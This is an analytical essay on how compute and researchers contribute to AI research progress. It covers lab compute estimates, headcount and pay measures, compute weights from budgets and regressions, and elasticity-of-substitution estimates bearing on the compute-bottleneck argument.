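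World capacity also includes much compute unrelated to research at the leading laboratories. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the running total, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or systems that select the advertisements and videos people see.

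The top laboratories' share of compute has been rising. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3x per year.

Estimates of operations at companies other than OpenAI are weaker. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google owns a very large number of chips and doesn't disclose how many its AI laboratory gets. The estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million, starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much power Anthropic had. The estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024, 209,000, comes from press reports of its spending. The two Anthropic estimates imply 5.7-fold growth in a year in which the company's spending grew 2.7-fold, and some of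 that difference may come from the change in method.

### How companies divide their compute

AI companies use compute to test research ideas (experimental compute), to train the models they release (training compute), and to run finished models, mostly for customers (inference compute). These categories overlap. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Most of the compute is used to run the model, but companies count it as training.

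Financial accounts usually combine experiments and training as research and development (R&D). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 percent of that spending. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

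*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It estimated the cost of a final run by dividing the number of operations the run needed by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent per chip. A run of 10^24 operations, on chips that achieve 25 percent of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. If the chips achieve only 15 percent, the same run costs $3.7 million.

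Final runs took 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's higher share is weak evidence that companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration, as one would expect because they can copy what has worked for others. About 40 percent of MiniMax's training cost comes from a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. The figures for the three companies support little beyond the claim that most research compute goes to something other than final runs.

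These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Chips sit idle when experiments crash or can't start until others finish, while engineers tune final runs to keep chips busy. If final runs take 10 percent of the money and use chips twice as efficiently as experiments do, they perform about 18 percent of the operations.

An older estimate puts research compute much lower relative to training. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates experimental compute for four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. It uses a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training, and applies that ratio to every company and year. Denain and Wu's figures imply about nine dollars on other research for every dollar on final runs, a ratio 27 times as high. (Cheryl Wu is an author of both papers.) The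 press report probably counted many runs that never led to a release as training, whereas Whitfill and Wu applied its ratio to the training compute of known models. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, growth rates are unaffected. But a fixed ratio also assumes that experimental compute grows exactly as fast as training compute, and Whitfill and Wu call experimental compute the coarsest of their variables.

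Training compute for frontier models may not grow in step with total R&D compute. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, even though its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion that year, as Epoch AI noted at the time.

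Those R&D figures also show that total compute can be a misleading measure of research compute. R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, as more went to serving customers. Spending on R&D compute grew 1.8-fold, and with 30 percent more computing per dollar, the number of operations grew about 2.3-fold. Applying the two shares to Epoch AI's estimates of year-end capacity gives about threefold growth instead. Both estimates are well below the 4.5-fold rise in OpenAI's total compute in 2025.

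Anthropic seems to devote more of its compute to research. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Its IPO filing lists compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Even half of the $8.9 billion would exceed its R&D compute spending for all of 2025.

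Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. For the week of July 13 to 20, "AI-driven" research and development took about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A growth rate can't be calculated from a single week. If the 12 percent covers both running AI agents and the experiments they launch, it also mixes inference and experimental compute.

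OpenAI has published a longer series on the inference its own researchers use, valued at the prices customers pay (*Research acceleration*, 2026). By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day. Willison (2026), describing OpenAI's chart, puts the figure at about $50 in April, so it rose roughly 12-fold in four months. Epoch AI likewise finds that the researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about once a month. A tenth of the staff each used more than $7,000 a day, which together with the median implies an average of at least $940.

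Agents' running time at OpenAI also grew. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked, and by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many. An hour of an agent's running time can be worth far more or far less than an hour of a researcher's, so this ratio measures how much inference OpenAI uses but is a poor measure of how much research the agents do. Monthly doubling cannot last long, because a use of compute that takes 12 percent of a fixed research budget would take 96 percent after three more doublings.

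Companies can also move chips between uses within days. In August OpenAI restricted where staff could run its new Astra model, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A published figure for the share of compute given to one use can go out of date quickly, and few companies publish any. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list the division of R&D spending between people, data, experimental compute and inference among the biggest gaps in what outsiders know.

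### Counting researchers

Leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. If OpenAI's research staff grew that fast, its research compute per researcher may hardly have risen in 2025, despite the large increase in its total compute.

But total headcount is a poor guide to the number of researchers. It includes sales staff, lawyers and the engineers who keep a product running, and a company that has just found a mass market needs many more of these employees. If a laboratory grows from 1,000 employees, 500 of them researchers, to 2,500 employees, 800 of them researchers, its headcount grows 2.5-fold but its research staff grows only 1.6-fold.

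Whitfill and Wu took their headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate research staff from other employees. They assume that research staff made up a constant share of each laboratory's headcount, which is hard to believe of OpenAI after ChatGPT. Companies' own counts can also be broad. In its figures for agent use, OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. That definition may be better for a production function, since experiments need working infrastructure, but a forecaster can't compare the resulting count with a count of scientists elsewhere.

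Job advertisements could help, because they name the role. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with data on staff numbers. But an advertisement shows only that a company wants to hire, and it may lead to ten hires or none.

A headcount also treats a new graduate and the inventor of a major technique as equal amounts of labour. Dividing the total wage bill by the pay of a standard researcher can correct for this, much as Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by a scientist's wage. If a laboratory has 90 researchers who earn the standard $500,000 each and ten who earn $5 million each, its wage bill is $95 million, which is equivalent to 190 standard researchers.

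This measure works badly during a bidding war. When Meta set out to catch up with its rivals in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages. If such offers double the pay of the ten stars in the example, the wage bill rises to $145 million and the measure rises to 290 standard researchers, though the same 100 people are doing the same work. When a star moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta's research labour rises and OpenAI's falls, but the number of researchers in the field stays the same.

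Pay data for AI laboratories are thin. Whitfill and Wu could calculate average pay from staff costs and headcount for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it published accounts as a nonprofit. For other years and companies, they estimated salaries from job advertisements, employee reports, American work-visa records and a Chinese recruitment site, and assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. They used the results as the price of labour, without adjusting for skill. If share awards have grown faster than salaries, their data understate how fast researchers' pay has risen.

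Another way to adjust for skill is to weight each researcher by their past papers or citations. This avoids the problem of bidding wars, but it misses people at companies that keep their best results secret, and it favours older researchers, who have had more time to collect citations. It can also be circular. If output and skill are both measured by counting papers, a fall in papers per person will look like a fall in skill, and research productivity will seem constant even if it changes. Using only papers from before the period under study reduces this problem, but it provides no way to weight people who have just entered the field.

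The growth rates below cover different periods and companies, so a forecaster can't combine them in one equation without adjusting them first.

| Input | Best current growth estimate | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity, worldwide | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Epoch AI | Counts chips sold for any purpose |
| Total compute at OpenAI | 4.5-fold in 2025 | Epoch AI | Converted from electrical power; the spending method gives 3.2-fold |
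| Compute spending at Anthropic | 4-fold a year since 2023 | You | Dollars, including inference for customers |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | Epoch AI | Few disclosures for closed models since early 2025 |
| Experimental compute | 2.3-fold to 3-fold at OpenAI in 2025 | Calculated from estimates by Epoch AI | Includes final training runs; relies on a projection |
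| Inference compute for research | Doubling monthly at OpenAI in mid-2026 | Epoch AI | A few months of coding-agent use, valued at customer prices |
| Researchers, by headcount | 2-fold to 3-fold a year, 2023 to 2025 | Company headcounts | Includes staff who do no research |
| Researchers, adjusted for skill | No reliable estimate | Pay data as in Whitfill and Wu | Pay reflects competition for staff as well as skill |

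## How much compute and researchers each contribute

If a laboratory's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and its staff doubles, its research effort grows between 2-fold and 3.3-fold. Where it falls in that range depends on the compute weight, α, for which forecasters have used values from 0.2 to 1. They can infer α from budgets, which show how much laboratories are willing to pay for each input, or from regressions, which compare projects that used different amounts of each.

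### Spending shares as weights

A laboratory's budget reveals α if the laboratory gets its research as cheaply as possible. Let p be the price of a unit of compute and w a researcher's pay, so that the laboratory spends pE on compute and wL on staff. One percent more compute costs pE/100 and adds α percent to research effort. One percent more staff costs wL/100 and adds 1−α percent. If extra effort is cheaper by one route than by the other, the laboratory can move money towards the cheaper one and get the same effort for less. At the lowest cost, therefore, both routes cost the same:

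pE / α = wL / (1−α), which gives α = pE / (pE + wL)

If a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research effort, compute's share of spending equals the compute weight, α. Suppose α is 0.7, but a laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff. Moving $1 million from staff to compute raises compute by 1.7 percent, which adds 1.2 percent to effort, and cuts staff by 2.5 percent, which subtracts 0.75 percent. Effort rises by about 0.4 percent with the same total budget, and the laboratory can keep gaining this way until compute is 70 percent of its spending.

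Doubling both compute and researchers doubles research effort by definition, but it may not double output. We can therefore infer only the ratio of the two output elasticities from spending shares. For example, a laboratory should spend 40% of its budget on compute and 60% on staff whether its respective elasticities are 0.2 and 0.3 or 0.4 and 0.6.

The spending shares of compute and researchers can also serve as weights in an index of research effort. As in growth accounting, the index's growth is the weighted sum of the growth in the two inputs. If the shares change between two years, statisticians usually average them, so a compute share that rises from 0.4 to 0.6 gets a weight of 0.5. The weights come from dollars, but the growth rates must be calculated from the number of computing operations and researchers.

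### Five decades of American data

Douglas and Verstyuk, who built the benchmark index, also used spending shares to model AI research over five decades with a single equation:

Y = Z · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is a measure of output, such as yearly papers or the benchmark index. K is the stock of computing power in the United States. Each year it grows by that year's investment in computers divided by the price of computing speed, minus depreciation. Nearly all of K's growth comes from falling prices, because investment rose only modestly. L is the number of Americans working as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists".

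The value of α comes from the 2017 national accounts for the industry that sells scientific research and development. Employees' pay made up about 80 percent of the industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Treating the other 20 percent as computing's share gives an α of 0.20. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives 0.45.

Estimating α from the AI data would have been risky because managers who see research going well tend to buy more compute and hire more researchers, so progress that had another cause can look like the effect of those inputs in a regression. Douglas and Verstyuk took α from elsewhere, so they had to fit only one number for each measure of output, the average level of Z, which moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope.

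R² is the share of the variation in output that the fitted line accounts for. It was 0.93 for patents, 0.88 for papers, 0.79 for computer chess ratings, 0.73 for the benchmark index, 0.71 for a language-modelling test and 0.66 for image classification. The number of data points ranged from 9 for language modelling to 26 for papers.

These R² values are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because a steadily rising line can fit a steadily rising series fairly well even when its slope is wrong. If output grows at a constant rate and a model predicts half that rate, R² is still 0.75. An R² of 0.88 is compatible with a predicted growth rate that is a third too high. The results rule out the idea that AI output doubles every two years along with compute, but they can't distinguish an α of 0.20 from one of 0.25.

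### What is left for researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk use their α of 0.2 to explain why papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. In ten years, compute doubles five times, growing 32-fold. Since 32^0.2 is 2, output doubles once.

But this leaves nothing for researchers to contribute, even though they have a weight of 0.8 and their numbers grew faster than total American employment. Measured in logarithms, output grew by 6.9 percent a year, and compute accounts for 0.2 × 34.7 = 6.9 percentage points of that. If the number of researchers doubled every ten years, they would add another 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.5 points, and output would double every five and a half years. To match the observed growth rate, Z would then have to halve every 12.5 years, which is a 16-fold fall over fifty years.

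The data show signs of such a fall. Papers and patents were mostly above the predicted line in the early decades and mostly below it in the last one. Douglas and Verstyuk treat Z as random variation around a fixed level, but for papers and patents it seems to have drifted down. Research may have become less productive, or the inputs devoted to AI may have grown more slowly than the national totals. Douglas and Verstyuk also conclude that increases in labour "translate almost fully into research output". This conclusion follows from the 0.8 they took from the industry accounts, and the history of AI provides little independent support for it.

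For benchmarks, the error is in the opposite direction, with predicted growth too low. The benchmark index doubled every two and a half to three years, a logarithmic growth rate of 23 to 28 percent a year. Compute accounts for only 7 percentage points of that. For researchers to account for the rest, their number would have had to grow by 20 to 26 percent a year, but growth in the occupation slowed considerably after 2000. Z must therefore have risen for benchmarks, although it fell for papers.

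### Which computers and which people

AI's inputs may also have grown at different rates from the national totals. The model assumes that AI used a constant share of all American computing, which Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose sixfold, its compute grew about 15 percentage points a year faster than K, which would add 3 points to predicted output growth. That would explain only a small part of the gap, because the benchmark index grew at least 16 points faster than compute alone predicts.

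They also consider a larger correction, which replaces the growth rate of K with that of training compute for milestone AI models. That compute doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. With α at 0.20, output would then double every 30 months, close to the pace of the benchmark index. But compute again explains all of the growth and researchers none, and the model now predicts that papers double four times as fast as they did. Training compute also doesn't have to grow at the same rate as the total stock.

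The count of researchers has similar problems. It includes computer systems analysts, many of whom maintain software for banks and hospitals. Douglas and Verstyuk argue that including them does no harm as long as AI researchers remain a constant fraction of the occupation, but an error in this count matters four times as much as an equal error in compute. If that fraction doubled in ten years, the model would underestimate output growth by 5.5 points a year, nearly as much as compute's entire contribution. The input data also cover only the United States, while the paper and patent databases cover the world, so when a Chinese university expands its AI department, Y rises but K and L don't.

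The value of 0.20 is a poor guide to today's AI companies. Douglas and Verstyuk call it an upper bound, because the part of value added that doesn't go to employees pays for more than computers. But value added leaves out whatever a firm buys from other firms, including rented computing. OpenAI owned very little of its compute in 2024, so the same method would miss nearly all the compute it used.

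Douglas and Verstyuk find further support in scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the compute used to train it. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute reduces the error by about a fifth. The exponents are usually between 0.05 and 0.15, not far from 0.20, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. A scaling law describes the effect of training the same kind of model with more compute, whereas α describes how much compute helps researchers find better kinds of model. The exponents also depend on how performance is measured, since squaring the measure doubles its exponent.

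### A regression on computer-vision models

National totals for compute and researchers both rise over time, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing projects from the same year avoids this problem. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) made this comparison in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* with 136 published computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021, of which 96 classified images and 40 located objects within them.

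The paper measures how much each model improved on the models other researchers were using as a baseline. It converts accuracy P into a level of technology, P/(1−P), so a rise from 80 to 84 percent takes technology from 4 to 5.25. The measured improvement is the same whether a benchmark reports accuracy or errors, which removes one of the flaws in Douglas and Verstyuk's index.

They estimated the compute used to train each model from details in the papers. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning publications. The network condensed the authors' records into a single number and used it to predict how many citations a paper would receive and how prestigious its journal or conference would be. On papers the network had not seen, this number explained more than 55 percent of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures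 such as past citations. The regression then related each model's improvement to its compute and its team's skill, adjusting for the year.

With both tasks combined, the elasticity of progress was 0.145 to 0.176 for compute and 0.278 to 0.298 for skill. These imply a compute weight of 0.34 to 0.37. For the two tasks separately, the compute weight ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. By comparison, equipment accounts for 3 to 20 percent of research spending in American academic science and engineering.

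The two elasticities add up to between 0.42 and 0.47, so doubling both compute and skill raises the rate of progress by less than 40 percent. This sum is λ, the exponent on research effort in the idea production function. But the regression compares individual teams, so it doesn't capture the effect of many teams duplicating one another's work.

The compute weight depends heavily on the scale used for skill. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. Squaring every team's score would leave the ranking of teams and the quality of the fit unchanged, but it would halve the elasticity for skill and raise the compute weight from 0.34 to 0.51. Compute doesn't have this problem, because twice as many operations means the same thing for every team.

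The regression also counts only the compute used to train the published model. A team that tried fifty designs before choosing one appears to have used no more compute than a team that got it right the first time. If a team with a promising idea can get more chips, the regression attributes some of the idea's effect to the chips. These are good reasons not to apply the results directly to a company that trains language models, but the results are still better evidence about AI than accounts that cover the whole research industry.

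### OpenAI's budget

OpenAI is one of the few leading laboratories for which outsiders have figures on both inputs. Its documents projected $700 million for salaries in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put its research compute at $1 billion. These figures make α, compute's share of the combined spending, equal to 1 / (1 + 0.7), or 0.59.

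Both numbers are uncertain. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's expected loss for 2024 excluded the shares it pays to staff. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that 1,500 employees cost $1.5 billion including shares, though The Information called this a guess. Using this estimate would lower α to 0.40. Neither pay figure separates researchers from other staff, and excluding the other staff would raise α again.

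The $1 billion for compute is an amortised figure, meaning that OpenAI spread a cost over several years in its accounts, so it may not match what its researchers used in 2024. It also excludes another $3 billion that the reports label as training. As final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute that year, much of that "training" was probably experimentation. Counting everything except the final runs gives about $4.5 billion. Depending on these choices, the same company in the same year has a compute weight anywhere from 0.40 to 0.87:

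| Compute counted as research | Salaries only, $0.7 billion | Pay including shares, $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute as reported, $1 billion | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| All R&D compute except final runs, $4.5 billion | 0.87 | 0.75 |

OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D in 2025, according to audited figures reported by the Financial Times and cited in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If R&D compute came to about $9 billion, as expected at the time, it made up less than half of that total. In 2024, it had made up more than three quarters of R&D compute and pay combined. OpenAI is unlikely to have changed how it does research that much in a year. The difference may partly come from share awards, which audited accounts normally include and which become more expensive as a company's value rises, even if its staff and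 their work stay the same.

### When budgets mislead

We could calculate α from even perfect accounts only if the laboratory could buy as much of each input as it wanted at the price it pays. When chips are scarce, a laboratory may be willing to pay far more than its contract price for more compute. If an extra chip were worth twice its price to OpenAI, the estimate of 0.59 would rise to 2 / (2 + 0.7), or 0.74. OpenAI also bought its computing from Microsoft, its largest investor, so it may have paid a price that other customers could not get.

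Hiring can distort the estimate in the other direction. A company that offers a newcomer more than its current staff earn may have to raise everyone's pay, so one more researcher can cost more than one salary. If the true cost is 1.5 times the salary, the estimate falls from 0.59 to 0.49. New staff also take up the time of those who train them. This takes a lot of time at a company that doubles its headcount every year, and the accounts don't record it as a cost of hiring.

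A laboratory might also buy chips or hire researchers for reasons other than the research they produce. Chips ordered for next year's customers can run experiments until those customers arrive, and hiring a famous researcher keeps that person away from a competitor. Budgets reflect these benefits as well as the contribution to research. Laboratories also commit to data centres years ahead, so this year's budget partly reflects what managers believed when they made those commitments.

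Estimating how much AI tools speed up research gives a rough check that doesn't use budgets. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that in April 2026 these tools had the same effect as making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work 1.6 times as fast, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute and data. At the middle of each range, overall progress is 17.5 percent faster, which requires algorithms to improve about 25 percent faster. Since 1.6^0.47 is about 1.25, engineering has a weight of about 0.47 in algorithmic progress.

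Engineering is only part of research labour, so the weight of all labour should be above 0.47 and the weight of compute below 0.53. Weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute would be consistent with this. The essay's figures are best guesses given without supporting argument, so they are weak evidence. But 0.45 is also close to the top of Besiroglu and colleagues' range and to the lower estimates from OpenAI's budget. For a modern AI company, a compute weight between 0.4 and 0.6 seems more plausible than 0.20.

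### What the weight does to a forecast

Many forecasters assume a value for α. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses 0.5. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves researchers out of its equation for algorithmic progress, which amounts to setting α to 1. The paper argues that this is plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, and that it simplifies the mathematics.

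The table below shows how much the choice matters when compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity did after 2022. Staff doubles every year in one column and stays the same in the other.

| Compute weight | Basis | Yearly growth in effort, staff doubling | Yearly growth in effort, staff constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Douglas and Verstyuk | 2.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.34 to 0.37 | Besiroglu and colleagues, both tasks | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold |
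| 0.45 | Consistent with the speed-up estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.59 | OpenAI in 2024, research compute and salaries | 2.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.87 | OpenAI in 2024, all R&D compute except final runs, and salaries | 3.1-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | Compute only | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |

When staff doubles every year, raising α from 0.20 to 0.59 increases the annual growth of effort only from 2.2-fold to 2.7-fold, but after five years this compounds to 53-fold versus 140-fold. Given the same steady growth in algorithmic efficiency, a forecaster who uses 0.20 will also estimate a return to research, r, about 25 percent higher than one who uses 0.59, because they attribute the same progress to less growth in effort.

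The choice of weight matters more when compute and staff stop growing together. Suppose yearly growth in compute drops from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold while staff continues to double. With α at 0.45, growth in effort falls from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold. With α at 1, it falls from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold. A model that leaves researchers out can fit the past well, because staff and compute grew together, and still overstate how much a shortage of chips would slow research.

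## Whether compute can replace researchers

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a laboratory with a compute weight of 0.5 could lose 99 percent of its chips and still do the same amount of research by employing 100 times as many researchers. This is hard to believe, because AI researchers mostly learn what works by training models and looking at the results.

### The elasticity of substitution

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function turns the ease of replacement into a parameter, σ, called the elasticity of substitution:

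R = [α · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here E and L are compute and researchers relative to their present levels, so E, L and research effort, R, all start at 1. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but it approaches Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and increasing either one can raise effort without limit while the other stays fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and increasing one alone raises effort only up to a limit.

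The table shows how much effort rises when the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed, with α at 0.5. For example, when σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so ten times the researchers give 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.8 times the effort.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
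| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If compute also grew tenfold, effort would rise tenfold in every row. Even when the inputs grow at somewhat different rates, σ makes little difference at first. If compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and staff doubles, effort grows 2.5-fold with σ at 0.5 and 2.6-fold with σ at 2. The gap widens as the ratio of compute to staff changes. After five such years, effort is up 59-fold with σ at 0.5 and 162-fold with σ at 2.

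σ matters most when one input grows much faster than the other, as research labour could if AI systems supplied it. In most of the years on record, both inputs grew together, so the data contain little information about σ.

In a CES function, α is the compute weight only at the starting point. If σ is 0.5, a tenfold rise in researchers raises the compute weight from 0.5 to 0.91, because compute becomes the scarce input. If σ is 2, the same rise lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.24.

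### The compute-bottleneck argument

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson sets out the argument that compute will hold back automated research, though he doesn't ultimately accept it. The argument is that researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments take compute. Better planning can save some compute, but beyond a certain point more thinking adds nothing. If ideas also get harder to find, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

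Researchers at Epoch AI restated this with a CES function, using Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that at about that value, even unlimited AI labour would make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as today. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply maximum speedups of between 2 and 100 times.

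The ceiling also depends heavily on the compute weight, α. With σ at 0.75, the ceiling is 16 if α is 0.4 and less than 5 if α is 0.6. The evidence on AI companies can't distinguish between those two weights.

Whitfill and Wu work out when progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. They consider a case in which AI systems can do everything a researcher does, and better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates as long as λ + φ is above 1. If σ is below 1, effort cannot rise above a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to keep progress accelerating.

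Even at σ = 1, where research effort has no ceiling, fixed compute limits the gain from adding researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the compute weight at about two thirds. With that weight, a tenfold rise in researchers raises effort only 2.2-fold.

Many forecasting models use a value of σ taken from the rest of the economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, the value in an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In this paper, σ describes how different research tasks combine, and "compute" means the compute that runs AI researchers. The paper explicitly leaves out compute for experiments, so its results don't show whether a shortage of it would stop an acceleration.

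### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (Their tables report 27 yearly observations, although the years they list add up to 25.)

They infer σ from how laboratories responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers. If a laboratory gets its research effort at the lowest possible cost, the CES function implies

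ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is again a researcher's pay and p the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. With σ at 1, the laboratory uses ten times as much compute per researcher and divides its budget as before. With σ at 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. With σ at 0.5, it uses only 3.2 times as much, and compute's share shrinks.

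Whitfill and Wu estimated the price of compute by matching each company to its cloud provider and to the chips it was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and the H100 in 2024. They then divided a chip's hourly rent by the number of operations it performs in an hour. Their regression gives each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the estimate of σ.

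Their second model starts from the worry that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. A test that was informative for a small model in 2018 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. They therefore replace E in the CES function with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford, x · E/T. T is training compute, and x reflects how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a run a thousandth the size of the real one is good enough, x is 1,000. The equation becomes

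ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

The two models give opposite answers. The table shows Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Total experimental compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
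| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors in the first row grow to 0.66 and 0.42. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

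The paper describes the alternative estimates as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is true of the second column. In the first column, however, the estimate of σ for 2020 onwards is within one standard error of 1, and using the different compute prices brings σ below 1. The finding that compute and researchers are substitutes is therefore fragile.

### Why the two models disagree

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, but frontier training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first model, which uses the price of compute itself, that share grew because laboratories bought much more compute as it became cheaper, as one would expect if compute replaces labour easily. In the second, which uses the price of a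 fixed-fraction experiment, the share grew because experiments became more expensive and laboratories still needed to run them.

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, training runs grow a thousandfold, and experimental compute per researcher rises 400-fold. In the first model, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute leads to a 400-fold rise in its use per researcher, so σ is log 400 / log 10, or about 2.6. In the second, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much relative to pay, but the number of these experiments per researcher falls only to 40% of its old level, so σ is about 0.2.

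Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both models. They have better data for the first, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, and it changes σ drastically. (This is a strike against the first model without being proof of the second, since a control variable can make a wrong model worse.)

The second model has a more serious problem. Because Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio of experimental to training compute, E/T is the same in every observation. If a laboratory ran fewer experiments because they had become more expensive, the data would not show it. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the regression unsurprisingly accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The fixed ratio can also distort the first model's estimate, because σ comes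 out too high if experimental compute grew more slowly than training compute.

Both of them later worked on the review by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive, and that seems right. The exercise still narrows the disagreement, because if we knew whether research needs experiments that keep pace with the frontier, we would know which of the two models to try to estimate properly.

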